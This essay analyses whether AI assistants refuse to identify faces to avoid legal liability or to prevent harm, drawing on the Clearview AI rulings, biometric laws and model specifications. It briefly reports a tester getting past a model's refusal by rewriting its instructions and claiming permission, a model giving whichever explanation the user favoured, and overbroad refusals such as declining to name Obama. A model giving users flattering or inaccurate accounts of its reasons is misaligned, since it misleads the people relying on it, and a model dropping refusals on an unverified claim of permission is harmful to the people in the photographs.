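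In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling. The lower tribunal had relied on Article 2(2)(a), which excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law". Clearview argued that this exclusion should protect a private company whose work is closely tied to that of foreign states, because one country shouldn't regulate another's policing. The Upper Tribunal held that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control, so a company isn't exempt because it sells to a foreign police force.

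They also read "monitoring" broadly enough to cover a company that automatically collects, sorts and stores people's data so that someone might profile them later, even if no human watches and a customer does the profiling.

No British court has yet decided whether Clearview broke the law. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide that question. In December 2025, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal doesn't appear to have ruled since.

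The outcome matters less for the largest AI developers than for Clearview, because their European offices already bring them under the GDPR. It matters more for a developer that has no European office but scrapes photographs, trains a model and publishes the weights. The Upper Tribunal's reading could cover such a developer if the developer sorted pictures so that others could profile the people in them. A collection of captioned images not organised by person looks less like monitoring.

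### What Clearview has paid and obeyed

Clearview seems to have paid little or none of its European fines. Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024) reports that the company hadn't paid its French or Greek fines when the Dutch authority announced its own in September 2024. By October 2025, Clearview had ignored fines of about €100 million, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*.

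Clearview doesn't appear to have obeyed the deletion orders either. France's regulator, the CNIL, gave it two months to comply and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and the CNIL imposed another €5.2 million, the penalty for 52 days. The Dutch authority treated Clearview's persistence after earlier sanctions as a sign that it was breaking the law deliberately. If Clearview's own figures are right, its database has roughly tripled since France ordered it to delete people's data.

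Mulcaire told TNW (2024) that the Dutch decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable". He may be right about enforcement, because Clearview has no known assets in Europe to seize and American courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' fines. But Clearview never formally objected to the decision, and the Dutch authority says the company can no longer appeal.

The decisions may have had more effect on customers. Clearview says it has none in the EU, and a police force in Sweden or the Netherlands would now take an obvious legal risk by signing up. The German government, however, proposed in 2024 to let the federal police search public databases like Clearview's, according to the Library of Congress. The proposal came after journalists used a similar tool to help find a terrorist whom the authorities had sought for decades. Legal scholars objected that the plan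 would breach the German constitution and EU law.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried to get around Clearview's unpaid fines by also targeting its managers. On 28 October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, under a section of the Austrian data protection act that makes some GDPR violations a crime. Executives could be personally liable and even go to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). noyb can only ask prosecutors to bring charges, and there is no public sign that they have done so, although PPC Land's headline uses the phrase "criminal charges".

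An AI developer with European staff, bank accounts and paying customers couldn't ignore a fine the way Clearview has, so the same decision would be a much more serious threat to OpenAI or Google.

### Which grounds would apply to an assistant

No regulator seems to have said publicly whether the Clearview decisions apply to general assistants. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, calls the British case important for how AI companies use personal data to train models. John Edwards, the British commissioner, welcomed the 2025 ruling as protecting people from having their images "unlawfully scraped and then used in a global online database". Training a model on scraped images fits the first part of that description, but it doesn't necessarily involve putting the images in such a database.

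Much of the French regulator's reasoning about legal basis also applies to AI developers. The woman at the lectern has no more of a relationship with an AI developer than with Clearview. The fact that her picture is online doesn't give either company permission to use it, and both use it to make money.

A developer would have three good replies. It doesn't gather each person's pictures into a profile, even if its training data contain fifty photographs of the same professor. It doesn't compute face templates. The public also knows far more about ChatGPT than it did about Clearview, although someone who has heard of ChatGPT may still not expect her conference photograph to be in its training data.

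Refusing to identify people helps a developer a little with the balancing test. The CNIL judged Clearview's collection by its purpose, so a developer could cite its refusals as evidence that it didn't collect photographs to identify people. But the refusals wouldn't supply a legal basis. If Clearview turned off its search box but kept its 60 billion images, it would still be storing people's photographs without a legal basis. A developer that keeps its training images has to justify storing them too.

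Of the regulators' objections to Clearview, refusing to identify people best addresses the objection to matching faces. The Dutch and British authorities found that Clearview broke Article 9 by processing face templates. Under that article, a regulator has much less reason to object to a model that computes no templates and won't name anyone.

The developer would lose that protection if it built its own face index for the assistant to search. The ICO treated Clearview's templates as special-category data as soon as the company generated them, before any customer ran a search. The developer could therefore break Article 9 by creating the index, even if its assistant refused every request. It also couldn't leave all the responsibility for searches to users, because the ICO held both Clearview and its customers responsible for them.

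Article 14 of the GDPR requires a company that gets someone's personal data from another source to tell that person about it. Clearview didn't do this adequately. An AI developer that scrapes photographs has the same duty, even if its assistant refuses to name faces. The developer can't write to everyone in its training data, and it would have to identify them before it could try. The GDPR makes an exception where informing people individually would take disproportionate effort, but the company must still take other steps, such as publishing the information. A clear public notice about training on photographs might therefore be enough.

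Access requests would be harder for an AI developer to answer than for Clearview. Clearview could find most of its pictures of a woman by running her photograph through its own search engine. A developer without a face index could search its captions for her name, but it would miss every picture that didn't mention her. Finding those would require computing templates for the faces in its training data, which is the kind of processing that got Clearview fined. The developer could avoid this under Article 11 of the GDPR, because a company that can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to collect more information just to answer her request. It would still have to reply to her, which Clearview often failed to do when people made such requests.

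Clearview can erase a person's data by deleting the photograph and its template from a database. An AI developer can delete the photograph from its training data, but the model may still have learned to connect the woman's face with her name. She could upload a portrait of herself and ask who it is, but if the assistant refuses to answer, she can't tell whether the model has learned her face. The refusal protects her from strangers, but it also makes it harder for her to know whether she has anything to ask the developer to erase.

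## Whether the refusals follow the law or the harm

Refusing to identify people from their faces lowers a developer's legal risk and protects strangers, so people argue about which is the real reason. They often mix up three questions: why a developer adopted its rule, what would justify the rule, and which requests the rule covers.

A company might refuse only because it fears a lawsuit in Illinois, and its refusals would still protect the woman on the train. Another company might care only about her and adopt a rule so broad that it also blocks a portrait of Alan Turing. Outsiders rarely see the discussions that led to a rule, so they can only guess at the motive. They can test which requests the rule covers by sending pictures to an assistant and recording the replies. They can also debate what would justify the rule, though no experiment will settle that.

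These tests also give weak evidence about motive, but only when avoiding legal risk and preventing harm would lead to different responses. A photograph of a stranger on a train doesn't help, because a developer worried about lawsuits and a developer worried about the stranger would both refuse to name her.

### Seven requests that could tell them apart

The table describes two hypothetical developers. One cares only about avoiding fines and lawsuits, and the other cares only about harm to the people in the pictures.

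| Request | Developer who follows the law | Developer who follows the harm | Documented behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a dead historical figure | Could answer in Europe, since the GDPR doesn't cover the dead | Answers | Unknown |
| Name a living head of state | Refuses if cautious, since Illinois makes no exception for public figures | Answers | InternVL3.5-14B named Donald Trump (2026). GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wouldn't name Barack Obama, a former president, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did (July 2025) |
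| Name the user from their own portrait | Answers with valid consent | Answers | Unknown |
| Name a friend who has agreed | Answers with valid consent | Answers | Unknown |
| Read a stranger's name off a badge | Usually answers, since nobody measures a face | Answers at a conference, may refuse on a train | Unknown for strangers. Claude Opus 4.6 named one public figure from context (2026) |
| Say whether two photographs show the same person | Refuses if cautious | Answers unless the match would expose someone | Claude Sonnet 4 usually matched invented people's faces to supplied identities, and GPT-5 did so less often (November 2025) |
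| Name a public figure for a user outside Europe, Illinois and Texas | Answers if it can tell where the user is | Answers, as it would anywhere | Be My AI identified nobody in any location, according to its maker (August 2026) |

Three of the seven rows have no documented behaviour. The closest evidence on dead people is a forum user's complaint that GPT-4V wouldn't name prominent people who had died.

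The July 2025 test doesn't fill the row for the user's own face, even though the tester uploaded his own profile picture. He didn't tell the models that it was his, and he was probably too obscure for them to recognise. To fill that row, someone famous enough for a model to recognise would have to upload their own portrait, say that it shows them, and ask the model for their name without giving it. The row for a consenting friend is also hard to fill, because most people's friends aren't famous.

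The last row would be much easier to fill, because testers in Illinois, Germany and Japan could send the same portrait of a head of state to the same assistant on the same day. No test like this seems to have been published.

### Evidence that the law matters

Near the start of the Model Spec, OpenAI lists three goals, and the third is to maintain its "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm." The sentence isn't about faces, but it is the best written evidence that legal risk shapes an assistant's behaviour. It also adds reputation, a motive that the table leaves out. A company might refuse to name faces because a news story about its chatbot unmasking strangers would be embarrassing, even if the chatbot broke no law and the strangers came to no harm.

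A legal motive could also explain the refusals to name Obama, since naming him in a campaign photograph is unlikely to hurt him and the Illinois act makes no exception for presidents.

But Google and Meta released models that named him under the same laws, so the law doesn't dictate the refusals. The law could still be why OpenAI's or Anthropic's models refuse, but neither company could say it had no choice.

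### A rule that stops at the Illinois border

Be My Eyes says the law is why its app doesn't describe faces in Illinois, but the app's refusal to identify people isn't limited to that state.

If developers refused to name faces for legal reasons, some of them might have limited the refusal to places with strict laws. Suppose half of legally motivated rules would be limited this way, compared with one in ten rules motivated by harm. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely, and then learned that a rule applied everywhere, should put the chance that harm explains it at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a fairly sharp difference between the explanations moves the odds only a little.

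There are also reasons to discount this evidence. Be My AI was built on an OpenAI model, so it may have inherited the model's refusal. A company that can't easily tell who lives in Illinois also has a legal reason to apply a rule everywhere, though Be My Eyes has the same difficulty with descriptions and still treated Illinois differently.

A change in the law provides another weak test. Illinois limited damages for repeat scans in August 2024, and eleven months later GPT-4.1 still wouldn't name Obama. A developer that based its rule on legal risk might have relaxed it by then, but Illinois still allowed large damages, and Texas had its own penalties.

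### Refusals that neither reason requires

Neither the law nor the harm easily explains a refusal to name Turing. He is dead, so the GDPR doesn't protect him and naming him can hardly harm him, but GPT-4V's launch rule made no exception for dead people. Living politicians are a less clear case. European law may well forbid a model from naming them by their faces, but the likely harm from naming one in an official portrait is close to zero.

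The simplest explanation is that developers were cautious about deciding which requests to allow. In its 2023 system card, OpenAI promised research that would give it "higher precision" in handling pictures of people, which suggests that the refusals were broad partly because the company didn't yet know how to narrow them.

A rule with no exceptions is also much easier to test. If the model should never name anyone from a face, every name it gives is a failure. If it may name dead people, serving politicians and anyone who has consented, testers need to know which group each person in each picture belongs to. They also have to check whether the model refuses to name people it is allowed to name.

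Some caution makes sense even for a developer that cares only about harm. Let *p* be the chance that the person in a picture is private, *H* the harm of naming a private person, and *C* the cost of needlessly refusing to name a public one. Refusing is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*H* + *C*).

If exposing a private person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the developer should have the model refuse whenever the chance that the person is private is above about 0.1%. The model's estimate could easily be higher than that for a teacher from a viral video or a minor actor. A developer that cared only about lawsuits could use the same formula with legal costs in place of harm, so a wide safety margin doesn't show whether the developer was trying to prevent harm or avoid lawsuits.

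But the formula doesn't explain why a model would refuse to name Obama. A model that recognises a former president on a campaign stage can be more than 99.9% sure that he is a public figure. The refusal must have another cause, such as the developer's preference for a rule that is simple to train or its reluctance to defend a list of exceptions. Developers may also be copying one another, since the list of limitations from AWS closely resembles Anthropic's.

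### Working out where a photograph was taken

Revealing someone's location can endanger them as much as revealing their name, but no biometric statute covers location. If developers had considered only harm, they might have treated the two alike.

In 2023, OpenAI treated identifying people differently from locating photos. It tested GPT-4V on geolocation (working out where a picture was taken) with public collections of images, including one from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from a street scene. OpenAI warned that this ability could reveal the whereabouts of people who didn't want to be found. But its list of requests that the model would refuse had identity at the top and did not include locations.

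OpenAI had an argument for treating locations differently from faces. GPT-4V usually couldn't place a photo more precisely than the right city, so someone would struggle to find a person with the model alone, and the ability was useful to people searching for a place or an item. A similar argument was available for faces, since the model could name few people who weren't famous, but OpenAI didn't accept limited ability as a reason to allow those requests.

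The law could explain why assistants restrict identifying faces more than guessing locations. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company can owe damages for scanning a face without consent, but not for guessing a city. The GDPR does cover the location of an identifiable person, and Italy's decision against Clearview AI mentioned location data, but a location isn't special-category data in itself. A developer worried about legal claims over biometric data would therefore restrict face identification first.

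There is also a reasonable explanation based on harm. Many pictures of places show nobody, or show people who left long ago. The location of a holiday photograph reveals where a woman was in August, while her name can lead a stranger to her employer, relatives and old posts for the rest of her life. Refusing every question about a place would also annoy far more users, because people have many ordinary reasons to ask where a beach or building is.

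That explanation has weakened as models have improved. OpenAI's later model o3 had a median error of 1.09 kilometres when locating photographs taken at private homes. A circle of that radius covers about 3.7 square kilometres, which might contain thousands of homes in a city but only a few in the countryside. A woman photographed in her garden has at least as much reason to worry about this as about a model that can't recognise her face.

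When a reporter asked about this risk in April 2025, OpenAI mentioned its safeguards against identifying private individuals. The reply makes sense if the company mainly feared that someone would connect a person with a place, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to work out where an unnamed woman lives.

The Model Spec would arguably support refusing to work out a private person's home from a photograph. In its privacy section, OpenAI treats home addresses as information a model shouldn't give out, even if they have leaked online. Locating someone's home is closer to that example than naming a senator is, but the refusal users encountered in GPT-4.1 was the one about faces.

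Anthropic's usage policy treats the two risks more evenly, since its ban on tracking people without consent covers both location and biometrics. Anthropic also forbids customers to identify or locate people from anonymous activity in order to harass or harm them. Neither rule forbids asking where a mountain is, though asking where a former partner now lives may break both. It is unclear how Claude and Gemini respond when asked to locate a person's home from a picture.

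### Why Anthropic can check its users' faces

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking a small number of Claude users to prove who they were. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that it hired Persona, a company that also supplies biometric age checks for ChatGPT. For an individual, the check works roughly like this:

1. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or other government identity document.
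2. If asked, the user also takes a live selfie with a phone.
3. Software computes a face template from the selfie and compares it with the document.

Anthropic has its customers' faces measured, although Claude won't identify Obama from his face. The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 calls the resulting data "facial geometry templates" and acknowledges that some jurisdictions may treat them as biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

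This is consistent under either explanation. A developer that refuses because of the law can ask the person in the selfie for consent, because that person is using the service, but it can't ask the woman at the lectern. A developer that refuses because of the harm can also accept the check, because it verifies, with the user's knowledge, a name they have already supplied and doesn't give anyone a stranger's name.

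Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also describes limits on how the pictures are handled. Persona holds them, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises to use them only to confirm who someone is and not to train models on them. It says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, so its stated reasons include both harm and law.

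Anthropic's policy describes users who "choose" to verify themselves, but their consent is less free than that word suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quotes a company spokesman who said the checks were for a "small subset of users". These are people whose accounts Anthropic has flagged for possible violations but not banned, and the check gives them a way to appeal. Someone who might otherwise lose an account she uses for work is under some pressure to agree. This pressure matters in Europe because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given.

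The checks also carry some risk of harm. The Next Web reports that about 2,500 files of Persona's data were accessible in an earlier security incident, although it is unclear how sensitive they were. A leaked face template is hard to replace. But the person being checked at least knows that the check took place and whom to complain to, unlike someone whose photograph a stranger uploads.

The checks show that Anthropic accepts the legal duties that come with face templates when it has a use for them and can ask the person first. Its refusal to name faces therefore can't be explained by a policy of avoiding all biometric data.

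That makes it more puzzling that Claude is supposed to refuse a woman who uploads her own portrait. The likely reason is that an uploaded portrait could show anyone, while a live selfie that matches a passport is good evidence that the face belongs to the account holder. Anthropic could in theory let verified users ask Claude about their own faces, but it would need their new consent, because it has promised not to use the verification data for anything else.

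### Why asking the assistant doesn't help

Users who are refused often ask the assistant why, and it typically mentions privacy. That answer is weak evidence of what the model can do, and even weaker evidence of why the developer stopped it from identifying people.

If the example replies in refusal training mention privacy, the model learns to mention privacy, regardless of what the developer's lawyers said when they approved the rule. If the examples give no reason, the model has to come up with one when a user asks, and it can draw on anything in its training data about face recognition. In both cases, the model can give a reason without any record of how the developer made the decision, much as a new employee can when reading a refusal from a script.

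A model trained to be agreeable may also adopt whichever explanation the user seems to favour. In one conversation recorded in *Contextual identity laundering*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave both policy and a lack of ability as reasons, after the user had said he was beginning to suspect the latter.

In the July 2025 test, GPT-4.1 answered "Sorry, I can't help with that" to the three pictures of famous people, but "Sorry, I can't identify this person" to the portrait of the tester. When he changed the instructions, it named the famous people and said of him, "I don't know." The wording of its first refusals may therefore have depended on whether it could name the person. Four replies are too few to be sure, and even a reliable pattern would show only whom the model could name, not whether OpenAI was concerned about lawsuits or about stalking.

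The changed instructions also claimed that the models had permission to name the people in the pictures, and they dictated how the reply should begin. The tester didn't try these two changes separately, so the permission may have made no difference, and the test doesn't show whether consent affects the refusals.

### What changes when a developer states its reason

Whether the rule against identifying people from their faces exists to comply with the law or to prevent harm matters because a model spec also has to guide the model in unforeseen cases, where the reason for the rule affects what the model should do.

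| Question | If the reason is the law | If the reason is harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule vary by country? | Yes, with local law | Only if the danger varies |
| Does it lapse when the law changes? | Yes, if nothing else forbids the answer | No |
| Does it yield to consent? | Yes, in the form the law requires | Yes, if the person understood and the developer can believe it |
| Does it cover contextual identification? | Not under biometric law, though other privacy law may apply | Yes, if the name would expose someone |

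OpenAI's Model Spec puts legal compliance and privacy at different levels. Compliance with local law is at the "system" level, where OpenAI can adjust a rule for a particular product or group of users. Privacy is at the "root" level, which no system message, customer or user can override. If the refusal to identify people from their faces belongs with local law, OpenAI could relax it in one country and keep it in another, and it should review the rule if the EU creates new exceptions for biometric data or Texas amends its statute again. If the refusal belongs with privacy, a change in the law gives OpenAI no reason to start identifying people.

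The two places also require different replies. When a local law forces the model to leave out something that the rest of the Model Spec would allow, the model must say what kind of information it omitted and why, so a refusal based on the Illinois act would have to mention the law. GPT-4.1's "Sorry, I can't help with that" came three months before this version of the Model Spec, but it would not meet this requirement. The privacy section doesn't require the model to name a legal reason.

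Legal rules tend to define consent by its form. Illinois requires a written release, so a friend's nod at the camera isn't enough, but her signature probably is, even if she didn't read what she signed. Under a rule based on harm, consent would depend on whether she understood what she was agreeing to and whether someone had pressured her. That is closer to what people usually mean by consent, but it is much harder for an assistant to check in a chat.

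Under the current Model Spec, a customer couldn't switch off the privacy rule by collecting consent forms, because the rule is at the root level. But the rule lets context help determine what is private, so a name that someone has agreed to share might not count as private in that conversation. If OpenAI wants models to reason this way about faces, an example in the Spec would help, since models could otherwise answer the same request about a friend differently from one day to the next.

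In an emergency, the root-level rules in OpenAI's Model Spec could be stricter than the law. European law might let an assistant tell a paramedic an unconscious passenger's name. But the Model Spec has root-level rules both to protect privacy and to try to prevent imminent harm, and when two such rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. Read literally, this means the model should withhold the name. OpenAI could avoid this result by deciding that a patient's name isn't private from the person treating her.

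**Contextual identification.** The legal and harm-based reasons for refusing differ most when the name comes from something other than a face. A rule based on biometric law doesn't cover identification from a banner, a tattoo or a friend's T-shirt. *Contextual identity laundering* argues that using such clues can cause the same loss of privacy as using a face. It proposes that the assistant search for a name only when the picture clearly comes from a public event or public media, and not when the user seems to want to track someone.

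That proposal would let an assistant name the woman at the lectern, whose name is in the conference programme. It would stop the assistant from using the company and first name on a train passenger's work badge to search for who the passenger is. If the aim is to prevent harm, a rule about faces alone gets both cases wrong. It stops the assistant from naming the speaker when it recognises her by her face, but allows the search for the passenger.

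The rules in Anthropic's usage policy rest on several different reasons. Anthropic forbids customers to violate "applicable privacy laws", so what that clause prohibits varies by jurisdiction, while other clauses depend on purpose or consent. The flat refusal to name people depends on none of these. Anthropic already had it in its developer guide in August 2025 but gave no reason for it there, so a customer with an unusual case can't tell from the guide whether local law, purpose or consent would matter.

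Stating the reason would also help the people in the pictures. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argued that people need to understand "how and why AI is treating them the way it is" so that they can question it. If a woman knows that an assistant withholds her name only because of an Illinois statute, she can expect less protection when she moves to Ohio. If the developer has committed to protecting her from strangers, she can reasonably ask why the assistant will still help a stranger find her house.
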